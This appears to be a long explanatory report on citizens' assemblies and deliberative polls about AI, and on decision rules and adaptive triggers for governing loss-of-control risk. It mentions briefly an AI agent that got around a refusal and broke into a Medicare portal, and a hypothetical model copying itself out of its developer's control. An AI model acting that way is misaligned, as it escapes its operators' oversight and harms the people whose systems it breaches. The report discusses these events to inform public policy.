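Organisers start by setting a question. A broad one, such as "How should our country govern AI?", leaves members free to choose their own priorities. A narrower one, such as "On what conditions may the council use an AI agent on its advice line?", limits that freedom, but the council is more likely to be able to act on the answer. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions they receive, and tend to treat them almost like mathematical problems. Whoever writes the question therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

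The next step is sortition, or selection by lottery. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who volunteer. Because volunteers are rarely typical of the population, organisers set quotas for traits such as age and education, or give people from groups with few volunteers a better chance in the draw. Months often pass between the draw and the first meeting, as *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) points out, and members who drop out in that time can make the panel less representative. Many organisers keep alternates ready to replace them.

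Members then learn about the subject from written material and experts, whom they can question. They discuss this information in small groups, usually with a facilitator who makes sure everyone gets to speak. Organisers may use a seating plan to mix attitudes and backgrounds at each table, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes. Finally, the groups draft recommendations, which the whole panel amends and votes on.

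### Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one of the few assemblies on AI in general. The centre, part of a federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with researchers at the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such events, designed and ran it.

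The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the organisers sent each a questionnaire about AI. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the 177, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to balance age, sex, education and political position. They drew replacements in the same way when someone declined.

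The adjustment clearly reduced the share of people with a university-level degree, from about 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the final group, or 15 people. Among everyone who answered the questionnaire, the share was 44%. About one in six of the graduates who volunteered got a seat, compared with more than one in four of the other volunteers. The draw was less successful with geography, since the small canton of Jura supplied a fifth of the members.

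The assembly met on two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, members agreed on rules for their discussions and heard a talk by Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center. He explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs, and covered its history, open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. On the second day, members did an exercise about unequal speaking time and heard more from experts, including Salathé and Olga Baranova of the Swiss organisation CH++. Working in groups, they identified eight clusters of issues.

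On the second weekend, members reduced the eight clusters to five issues by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Five groups each took one issue and set objectives for it. On the last day, the groups drafted proposals, some for society at large and some for politicians. The whole assembly then debated the proposals and voted where necessary, while an editor changed the wording on a large screen as members watched.

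The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although its English text lists 19. Members asked for a federal office for AI, long-term research funding, public education about AI, and more money for sport and culture so that people would keep meeting in person. They proposed a tax or levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright, an independent body to audit AI providers and users, and a federal task force on cybercrime.

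### What happened to the fear of losing control

The questionnaire gives an idea of what people feared before the assembly met. The table lists their answers next to the proposals closest to each concern.

| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned | Closest proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious use | 81% | Task force on cybercrime |
| Fakes and disinformation | 77% | Label for human work |
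| Loss of privacy | 65% | Audits; courses on data protection |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None that addresses it directly |
| Job losses | 59% | Levy on AI providers; retraining |
| Biased decisions | 50% | Audits of ethical practice |

More respondents were very concerned about uncontrollable AI than about job losses, yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to control. Respondents also chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all answers, which means about 40% of respondents chose it. Only a tenth of invited households answered, so these figures may not hold for the whole region. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put some people off.

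In the preamble to their proposals, members called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a short summary by the organisers, lists "meaningful human control" among the foundations of the proposals. But the preamble is about people letting AI decide for them and coming to depend on it. It does not specify what should happen if a system acts against its operators' wishes, or who should test for that.

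The programme may explain part of the gap. EPFL AI Center's list of speaker topics does not include loss of control, so members who wanted to discuss it would have had to raise it themselves, with little material to work from. Members also had to develop proposals on each issue for Swiss society and politicians, which is easier for retraining than for a system that an American company builds and runs. They could still have asked the government to press for international tests.

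Members may also have considered the danger and thought it less urgent. They could be very concerned about six things when filling in a questionnaire, but the assembly had room for only five issues. "Uncontrollable" is also vague, and some respondents may have been thinking of companies that nobody can control, which a federal AI office might help with. The organisers could have narrowed down these explanations by repeating the question at the end and asking members why they had left the subject out. They did find that members' opinion of AI had become more favourable on average, but someone can like AI better and still fear losing control of it.

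### How many people are enough

A small panel can include nobody who holds a given view. If a share *p* of the population holds the view and organisers draw *n* people at random, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a view held by 5% of people and a panel of 40, that is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

| Share of people who hold the view | Panel of 9 | Panel of 40 | Panel of 100 | Panel of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
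| 1% | 91% | 67% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 63% | 13% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 39% | 1.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The panel's size cannot explain the Swiss result, because a concern shared by 63% of people should have had about 25 supporters among the 40 members. A small panel is more likely to leave out people with unusual knowledge, such as someone who has lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm. Quotas guarantee places only for the traits that organisers record. The Swiss organisers had asked volunteers about their fears as well as their age and education, so they could have balanced the panel on fears too, but every extra quota makes the others harder to meet on a panel that small.

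A larger panel does not necessarily bring a rare view into each group's discussion. If 500 people talk in groups of ten, about 25 of them will hold a view that 5% of the population shares, but around 60% of the groups will have nobody who holds it. Researchers will find the view in their survey even though most participants never hear it from someone who believes it.

*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) uses a stricter standard from the political scientist James Fishkin. Under this standard, a panel should decide roughly what the whole population would decide if everyone deliberated. Small panels can easily fail this test. Suppose 45% of an informed population would support a ban on some use of AI. Supporters would still be the majority in about one in five random panels of 40, assuming members did not influence one another. A close vote in a small assembly is weak evidence of what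 the public would want, so organisers should publish the vote count.

*The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a language-model tool that raises perspectives missing from a deliberation. Its developers used it in a three-day assembly of 19 students on a university's climate policy. The organisers had not chosen the students by lottery, so the group was a suitable test of whether the tool could introduce absent views. Such a tool may help a group notice an argument it has overlooked, but its output is only a guess at what the missing people think, and those people still have no vote.

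### Deliberative polls on agents and chatbots

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several large polls on AI. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on one from November 2025, in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. The lab ran it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Civil society organisations and academics checked the briefing material for balance. Participants read this material, talked in small groups on an online platform with AI-assisted moderation, and questioned experts.

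According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. During the deliberations, they became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as asking the user's permission before completing an action. They preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms rather than assume them, and consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

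Neither account gives percentages for opinion before and after deliberation, so a company could cite "openness" to medical agents whether support had risen by three points or by thirty. The sponsors also had an interest in the questions. Meta's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. These questions are useful to companies designing products, but they give participants little reason to discuss what agents might do without permission. Requiring approval protects a user only if the agent asks for it, and OpenAI's agent was trying to get around a refusal when it broke into the Medicare portal seven months later.

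An earlier Stanford poll on chatbots, with Meta as a partner, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to CDDRL, the lab's parent centre at Stanford, there were 166 small groups, and each country had a separate control group. Participants came to view AI more positively, especially those who had known little about it. The views of chatbot users and non-users also moved closer together. Before the discussions, for example, non-users were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024).

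Control groups matter because opinions on AI can change for reasons other than deliberation. If a new model comes out between the surveys taken before and after the discussions, people who took no part will have heard about it too, and researchers can subtract the change in their answers. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, an October 2025 poll by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on the rules in Colorado's AI law, compared 254 participants with 340 people who had not deliberated. That law covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, so the poll was not about loss of control of AI.

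Another poll with a control group covered governments' use of AI to decide where refugees should live, to help unemployed people into work, and to inform parole decisions. Participants became more supportive after learning about these uses, according to CDDRL. But learning about AI does not always make people like it more. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend rather than being selected by lottery, and most were already worried, so they did not resemble a mini-public. Still, the result suggests that what people learn matters more than learning itself.

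The discussion itself also has an effect. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed while deliberating strongly predicted how their group's opinion shifted afterwards. The link was stronger when they justified their statements well, but no stronger for new arguments than for familiar ones. Encouragingly, this suggests that participants respond to reasons. But a group may also move towards the side with the better speakers, and someone who has only just heard of a risk will find it hard to argue for taking it seriously.

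### A Brussels jury on rationing electricity

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a jury on an AI system that does not exist yet. During a brownout, when there is not enough electricity for everyone, the system would decide which households in Brussels got power and how much. The researchers wanted to know what principles residents would want the system to follow and what they would forbid it to do.

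The organisers recruited about 100 volunteers online and in the street and drew 20 of them, but only 14 came to the first session. Attendance fell to 12 at the second and nine at the third, although the jurors were paid and the eight-hour sessions were held at weekends. A panel of nine has a 13% chance of missing a view held by a fifth of residents, the same chance that a panel of 40 has of missing a view held by a twentieth.

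Jurors spent about a third of the time learning. A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence, and jurors took home a folder of plain-language material. Because nobody had experience of such a system, the researchers then used speculative fiction. Each juror wrote a utopian or dystopian story of up to 15 lines about life with the system, saying when and where it took place, who was there and what happened. An image generator produced pictures for the stories.

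Jurors also ranked values and types of household. In one exercise they had to choose which of two fictional households should keep its power, knowing very little about either. They argued about vulnerability, solidarity and equality, and the discussion became emotional. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded from this that some dilemmas may be too complex for an AI system to settle.

The jury produced seven principles. One requires the system to meet everyone's basic needs, another to favour disadvantaged people, and a third to check the situation before cutting anyone off. The others cover discriminatory data, privacy, algorithms that outsiders can inspect, and users' objections. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list closely resembles the abstract principles that experts write without consulting anyone. Jurors had asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, but the researchers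 could not answer because nobody had designed it. A story can help people imagine such a system, but jurors need details to write rules an engineer could follow.

The researchers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, because the project that paid for the jury was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The researchers' openness about this decision makes the study more useful than many favourable reports. If organisers are not allowed to let members reject a system, they should tell them so at the beginning, and nobody should later cite the members' principles as consent to the system.

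### A workshop that did not seek agreement

Juries and assemblies usually look for common ground, which can hide the disagreements a government most needs to know about. Smith, Patel and colleagues therefore chose not to aim for consensus in their workshop on whether companies should publish their AI models, data and code, reported in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). The organisers invited participants instead of selecting them by lottery, and 75 people registered. More than half worked at universities, a fifth for civil society or non-profit organisations, and about 15% in industry.

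After a day of talks, groups of seven to nine spent a day in three sessions. They described a world they would like to live in ten years from now, proposed actions that would lead to it, and listed questions for research. They agreed fairly easily on the vision, which included shared prosperity, democratic control and a healthy environment. Conflicts appeared when they moved on to actions, and Smith and colleagues identified four:

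- Is openness valuable in itself, or only when it serves another aim, such as equality?
- Should effort go into releasing more models, or into helping more people use them?
- Should openness be compulsory, or depend on the circumstances?
- Is openness enough, or does its value depend on who builds, governs and uses the systems?

The proposals dealt with practical questions and included "Safe harbor for open developers" and a "Liability regime that holds developers accountable for foreseeable harms". One group wrote both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". If the group had been pressed to agree, it might have settled on "responsible openness", which both sides could accept because each would interpret it differently.

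This approach gives policymakers a list of choices but not the number of people who favour each. Participants rarely argued openly about the conflicts, and Smith and colleagues found most of these conflicts afterwards by comparing proposals. The main analyst had helped to lead the workshop, so another analyst might have found different ones. A company can also exploit an unresolved list by choosing the kind of openness that suits it and pointing out that some participants wanted that kind.

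An assembly can avoid both problems by voting on each disputed proposal and publishing the minority's reasons with the result. For the advice line, members might vote 24 to 16 that an AI agent may answer questions about benefits, and the minority might add that it would agree if a human adviser checked every refusal. The council would then know that this safeguard could win over most of the proposal's opponents.

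### Briefings, volunteers and quarrelling experts

Critics often say that whoever briefs the members decides the result. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* calls dependence on sponsors and organising committees the main weakness of citizens' assemblies. The Swiss case gives some reason for concern, because an AI research centre organised and helped pay for the assembly, and one of its professors spoke on each of the first two days. The members' proposals included lasting research funding, with EPFL as one example.

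The organisers can cite the exit survey, in which 39 members gave EPFL's neutrality an average score of 9.8 out of 11. Respondents to the original questionnaire had also trusted universities far more than technology companies, so members might have wanted to fund research anyway. But the ratings show only that members did not feel pushed, and it is much harder to notice that a subject was left out than that a speaker exaggerated. A better safeguard is to let people with opposing views approve the programme beforehand, and to give members time and money to call their own witnesses. Organisers could also hold two assemblies on the same question, include a speaker on loss of control in only one, and compare the recommendations.

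Relying on volunteers creates a separate problem, because weighting can correct only for the traits that organisers measure. Jurors in Brussels said they had joined partly because they were already interested in AI or civic affairs. In Switzerland, the 177 volunteers differed only modestly from the 734 people who answered the questionnaire. For example, 7% of the volunteers placed themselves on the political right, compared with 11% of respondents. Less is known about the 90% who did not reply, some of whom may avoid AI or feel that nobody listens to them. Supporters of assemblies can reply that ordinary consultations attract an even narrower group, including paid lobbyists. That is a good reason to prefer assemblies, but it does not justify describing their members as "the public". Paying participants, providing childcare and visiting people who ignored the letter would bring in some of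 those missing.

Expert disagreement is a bigger problem for public deliberation about AI than about most subjects. Stanford's polls use panels of competing experts, which prevents one speaker from presenting a contested opinion as settled fact. But the sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study argued for eight weeks and hardly changed each other's estimates. Forty residents cannot settle that dispute in an afternoon, and they may believe whichever speaker they like more.

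A citizens' assembly can recommend AI policies without settling the experts' disagreement about the risk of extinction. Members can ask each expert what evidence would change their mind and which precautions they would support even if their own view turned out to be wrong. If a sceptic and a pessimist both want companies to report escaped AI agents within 72 hours, members can recommend that. If the experts recommend conflicting policies, members can say which mistake they would rather risk.

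### Bringing in an unfamiliar risk

People who have received a scam call already understand scams, but few people have seen an AI system evade its operators. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) uses the term "existential fatigue" for the tendency to disengage from risks that seem remote. This fits the Swiss proposals better than the Swiss survey, in which most people said they were very concerned. The members who made the proposals may not have known what to propose.

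*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends that advocates of regulation talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. That may be good advice for a campaign, but an assembly is supposed to inform its members, including about dangers that are hard to picture. If organisers leave out loss of control because it wins little support, they cannot treat members' failure to raise it as evidence that the public doesn't care.

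None of the lottery-based assemblies, juries and polls described here made loss of control its main question. The "AI Risk Inquiry" of Project Save the World, an organisation concerned with global dangers, did discuss superintelligence. According to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), members signed up for five weekly conversations from late October 2025, the last of which was public, and promised to study before each one.

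Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* reports that the inquiry's members agreed more readily on labelling than on control. They wanted every internet post to show where it came from, and people always to know whether they were dealing with a machine. They weighed the advantages and disadvantages of developers publishing their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, and some favoured publication because it would spread control more widely. They also recommended that an informed citizens' assembly consider unemployment, environmental damage and deception. Because the members were self-selected, their conclusions reveal little about public opinion, but the inquiry shows that people outside the AI industry can discuss the subject for several weeks.

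Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global assembly to consider the pace of AI development. A national or regional assembly could start with a smaller question, such as what a company must prove before it runs an agent without the usual safeguards. Its members could study the Medicare breach, which happened after the Swiss assembly and made an abstract danger a documented event. They could then hear from one speaker who thinks such incidents will stay manageable and one who does not.

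An assembly on AI in general could let members choose four of its five issues and reserve the fifth for loss of control. Members would lose some freedom over the agenda, but they could still conclude, after hearing the evidence, that the risk needs no new policy.

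## Choosing a policy without probabilities

An assembly may have to agree on one policy even after hearing experts predict different futures. Its members can judge how each policy would turn out in each future, then apply a decision rule, which is a procedure for turning those judgements into a choice. Several decision rules need no probabilities, but they can favour different policies, so the group also has to choose a rule.

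### Three rules and one table

Suppose an assembly is considering three national policies on the most powerful AI systems. The government could add no new rules, impose limits once agreed signs appear, or immediately halt the training of more powerful systems. Members compare these policies in three scenarios. In "slow change", AI improves gradually and its harms stay manageable. In "fast progress", it improves quickly but people keep control of it. The third scenario is loss of control.

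Members score the loss from each policy in each scenario, counting both the harm AI does and the benefits people miss. These figures are invented:

| Policy | Slow change | Fast progress | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Triggered limits | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Immediate halt | 40 | 50 | 50 |

Let L(a, s) be the loss from policy a in scenario s. The worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, compares the largest loss each policy could bring:

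choose the policy a with the smallest value of max over s of L(a, s)

The largest losses are 100, 60 and 50, so this rule favours the immediate halt.

The regret rule, associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, takes account of what was achievable. Regret is the gap between a policy's result in a scenario and the best result any available policy would have had there:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the lowest loss any policy has in s

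The group chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The lowest losses in the three scenarios are 0, 0 and 50, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Slow change | Fast progress | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Triggered limits | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Immediate halt | 40 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Triggered limits win easily. They are never the best policy in any scenario, but they are never far behind it.

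A robustness rule starts from what people would find acceptable. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend asking what outcome would be good enough and then looking for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In the table, the group sets a highest acceptable loss, T, and chooses the policy for which L(a, s) ≤ T in the most scenarios. The result depends heavily on T:

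| Highest acceptable loss | No new rule | Triggered limits | Immediate halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 scenarios | 2 scenarios | None |
| 50 | 2 scenarios | 2 scenarios | 3 scenarios |
| 60 | 2 scenarios | 3 scenarios | 3 scenarios |

The case for triggered limits assumes that they work. If the signs appear too late, or the government ignores them, the limits may prevent none of the damage. Their loss in the third scenario is then 100 instead of 60 and their regret there is 50, so all three policies tie on regret at 50. The tie is misleading, because failed limits are worse than no new rule in two scenarios and better in none. Before applying the regret rule, a group should discard any policy that is worse than another in at least one scenario and better in none.

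Even if the limits reduced the loss only from 100 to 95, their largest regret would be 45, still the smallest of any option. Members who choose the limits by comparing regrets should therefore ask whether they would want limits that prevent only a twentieth of the damage.

### Where the public's judgement enters

Applying these decision rules takes only arithmetic, but members must first use their judgement, starting with which scenarios belong in the table. If they remove loss of control as too far-fetched, the "no new rule" policy has no losses, and no other policy can beat it under any of the three decision rules. Adding a scenario can matter as much. Suppose members keep loss of control and add a scenario in which a hostile country goes on building AI after theirs has stopped, with losses of 20 for no new rule, 40 for triggered limits and 90 for a halt. The largest losses for the three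 policies are then 100, 60 and 90, and the worst-case rule favours triggered limits. Members don't need to agree on a scenario's probability to keep it, but they need some reason to think the evidence leaves it open, which is roughly what Lohn means by plausibility.

Members also have to decide how to score losses, for instance how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. If they scored every loss in the loss-of-control column ten times as high, the losses there would be 1,000, 600 and 500. The largest regrets would be 500 for no new rule, 100 for triggered limits and 50 for the halt, so the halt would be best on regret too. This holds whenever members multiply the column by more than five. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will multiply it by far more than that, so members who disagree about longtermism will also disagree about the scores. A single score also hides who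 bears the loss. A halt might mainly hurt investors and patients waiting for new medicines, while an accident could hurt people who never used AI.

The group still has to choose a decision rule. The worst-case rule suits people who could not recover from a bad outcome. The regret rule suits officials who will have to defend their choice against the alternatives they rejected, and a robustness rule suits a group with a firm standard, such as a legal safety limit. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives weight α to each policy's smallest loss and 1 − α to its largest. In the original table, the halt has the lowest weighted loss if α is below 0.25, triggered limits do if it is between 0.25 and 0.8, and no new rule does if it is above 0.8. Members who disagree can at least use these ranges to see how optimistic they would have to be to prefer each policy.

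An organiser should ask members to choose a rule before anyone calculates the results. Otherwise, people who already favour a policy can pick whichever rule supports it.

### Robust decision making

Three scenarios leave out most of what could happen. Around the turn of the millennium, analysts at RAND developed robust decision making, which uses a computer to test policies in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as "deliberation with analysis": participants define their objectives together, work with experts to produce relevant information, and then reconsider their objectives and choices. The process has five steps:

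1. Participants list their goals, the policies open to them and the uncertainties, and analysts build a model that connects them.
2. The computer calculates how each policy performs in many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions in which a policy misses its goals.
4. Participants compare the policies' strengths and weaknesses under those conditions.
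5. They design better policies and test those as well.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how fast new technologies would become cheaper and how much damage climate change would do. They selected 1,611 futures that matched the record of economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. Emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

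The combination of tax and subsidy had low regret in most of these futures. The tax alone did better only where climate damage was small or new technology spread easily, and even there the combination was not much worse. The researchers then used a computer to search for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none. People who disagreed about the climate could therefore support the same policy, as long as they accepted the model.

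The fourth step is also where people who prefer rough numbers can use them. Participants can ask how likely a bad scenario would have to be before they should change policy. In the assembly's table, suppose slow change and fast progress are equally likely whenever people keep control. The average losses are then:

| Chance of loss of control | No new rule | Triggered limits | Immediate halt |
|---|---|---|---|
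| 10% | 10 | 17.3 | 45.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 36.3 | 47.5 |
| 80% | 80 | 50.5 | 49 |

Adding no new rule has the lowest average loss if the chance is below about 24%. Triggered limits have the lowest between 24% and 76%, and the halt has the lowest above that. Two members who say 30% and 70% can stop arguing about the odds, because both estimates support triggered limits. Members who say 5% and 30% still have reason to argue, because their estimates support different policies.

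The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, would go further and have people act on their best estimate even when the evidence is poor. But the policy with the best average result on one estimate may be disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well. Someone whose best guess is 10% would choose no new rule and do about 7 points better than with triggered limits. If 50% would have been just as reasonable an estimate, that choice does about 14 points worse at 50%. Checking the choice against a range of estimates takes little extra work.

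Applying the full method to AI is much harder than applying it to carbon taxes. Nobody has a model of AI development that can reproduce fifty years of history, and one built from guesses would give thousands of results that all depend on the same guesses. Evidence that the method improves decisions is also limited. Mogensen and Thorstad note that evaluations have examined how decision-makers use and perceive its tools, because the long-term results of the decisions are not yet known. Lempert nevertheless argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that such methods can repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. For AI, it is more realistic for a group to test a proposal against a few dozen futures and improve it wherever it fails.

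### Plans that change when agreed signs appear

Triggered limits are an example of an adaptive plan, in which a government takes some steps now and decides in advance what would make it do more. Auckland Council, in New Zealand, explains the idea using the example of rising seas. Planners map several series of actions, called pathways, and agree on a trigger, such as a certain frequency of floods. When floods become more frequent than that, the council takes additional or different action, before serious damage occurs. The council doesn't have to predict when the sea will reach a given height, and it avoids committing early to buildings that may end up in the wrong place.

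An adaptive plan needs signposts to watch, a trigger value for each, an action that follows, and somebody with the authority and money to take it. The trigger has to come well before the danger, because the action takes time. Suppose people would be alarmed by an AI system that could carry out a 40-hour hacking project on its own. If the length of project AI can manage doubles every four months and limits take a year to bring into force, that length will double three times before they apply. The government would therefore have to act when AI can manage a 5-hour project, since 5 × 2³ = 40. If it waited until AI could manage a 40-hour project, AI would be able to manage 320-hour projects by the time the limits applied.

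These figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows why early triggers look premature. At 5 hours, nothing alarming has happened and progress may still slow. Triggers can also fail if AI improves in a sudden jump or if the government has no access to the test results, and the abilities of a system inside a company are harder to measure than a flood.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers, promising stronger precautions when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. But these triggers are internal to each company and cover one type of hazard at a time. They don't cover, for instance, a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how serious the situation is. Commitments can also weaken. The paper reports that since February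 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown depend on what its rivals can be shown to be doing. A warning sign could therefore appear without any limits following, as in the version of the table where triggered limits fail.

A trigger can raise a false alarm or miss a real signal. False alarms cost money and, as Mengesha observes, make people trust the system less and press for looser standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. An assembly can't calculate the right balance between these errors, but it can recommend different standards for different actions. One worrying test result might be enough to require an inspection, while a halt might need two independent signs. The plan should also state what evidence would end the limits, or people who fear permanent restrictions will oppose even temporary ones.

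Uncertainty about the danger point also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which participants had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. He proposes a public registry of each organisation's intentions. An authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Some might have to deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act. He also suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation. This is riskier, because a company could earn the reward just by writing a good plan, and regular drills would be a better test of whether it could carry the plan out.

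### Which powers a government would need in a crisis

A trigger is of little use if the government can't carry out the action it calls for. Mengesha and colleagues therefore asked which capabilities a government would need across many AI crises, without first ranking the crises by likelihood. They cite Britain's pandemic planning as a warning. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

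The researchers built a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. The features for loss of control were whether few or many actors had the technology, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Eight combinations in each class would make 32 scenarios, but the paper reports 28 in one place and 29 in another.

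A capability in this study is an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. The researchers listed 65 and rated each one they examined on five questions for every scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could replace it?
- Would its effect be negligible, partial or major?
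- Would its side effects be low, significant or severe?

They call a capability indispensable in a scenario if it is needed, has no substitute and is at least partly effective. Side effects play no part in that test, so a power to shut down services that hospitals depend on could count as indispensable. For choosing what to build, they offer several rules:

| The government's aim | What a capability must offer in a scenario |
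|---|---|
| Help without backfiring | At least a partial effect, without severe side effects |
| Change the outcome | A major effect, without severe side effects |
| Avoid harming others | At least a partial effect, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| Leave no gap | At least a partial effect, and no substitute |
| Insure against the worst | The same, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

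The researchers then counted the share of scenarios in which each capability passed. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only major effects, because these two capabilities help in many crises but usually only a little. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment passed in 32%, the highest share.

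Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. A single one could require up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the researchers rated, whereas biological scenarios required few. The gap between the capabilities a crisis required and those a government could improvise in time was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can provide part of the response. The four capabilities for containing computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure were needed only in scenarios that threatened humanity's existence.

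These results are provisional. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they kept the most severe one, which probably increased the demand for emergency powers. The figure of 12 out of 13 also partly reflects their definitions. A capability counts as having no substitute if other necessary measures depend on it, so when measures depend on one another in a chain, each can count separately.

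Governments can adopt two of their recommendations without much confidence in the figures, because both cost little. Governments should decide in advance which institution leads the response to each kind of crisis, and check that they have working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. The slow handling of OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach supports this. More expensive or intrusive powers need a fuller study, and residents could help decide which side effects count as severe. The method does not show when a government should invest in a capability, so governments would have to combine it with signposts.

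### Excessive caution, hidden probabilities and extra options

Critics of the worst-case rule say it is overcautious. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that combine climate and economics, Cai (2025) calls the rule's results "often too conservative" and considers the regret rule less so. In the assembly's table, the halt does 10 points better than triggered limits if people lose control of AI, but 30 or 35 points worse if they don't. The worst-case rule would favour the halt even if that 10-point advantage were only one point. Supporters can answer that the rule is meant to be cautious when nobody could correct the mistake, but that argument is more convincing when a policy makes a large difference to the worst case.

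The rule also gives no guidance if every policy could end in extinction, for example because a halt might provoke a nuclear war. The largest possible loss is then the same for every policy. One response is to ignore scenarios where every policy turns out badly. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared decision rules by the axioms, or basic requirements, they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that ignoring a scenario can be consistent with Milnor's later axioms if all its outcomes are worse than every outcome in the other scenarios. But some policies may still lead to less terrible outcomes than others within that scenario, so a group would do better to compare them there before ignoring it.

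A second objection is that choosing scenarios implicitly assigns them probabilities. A robustness rule counts the scenarios in which a policy is acceptable, and Mogensen and Thorstad note that this gives the same ranking as treating all the scenarios as equally likely. The count also changes when a scenario is divided in two. If a policy is acceptable when its regret is no more than 10, no new rule and triggered limits each pass in two of the three scenarios. Splitting fast progress into two similar scenarios puts no new rule ahead by three to two, while splitting loss of control instead puts triggered limits ahead by the same margin. Duplicates don't affect the worst-case and regret rules, but leaving a scenario out still has the same effect as calling it impossible.

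Mogensen and Thorstad discuss counting sets of probabilities instead of scenarios as a possible reply. If the evidence is too poor to make any one set correct, the share of sets that favour a policy is not itself a probability. They are unsure how convincing this is, and find the objection harder to answer when people count scenarios directly, since exactly one future will happen. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the mix of scenarios in their own library acts as a hidden set of weights. They reply that they chose the features in advance and published them, so others can object. A group can also split, merge and remove scenarios to see whether its choice changes. If it does, members have found a judgement about likelihood that they need to discuss openly.

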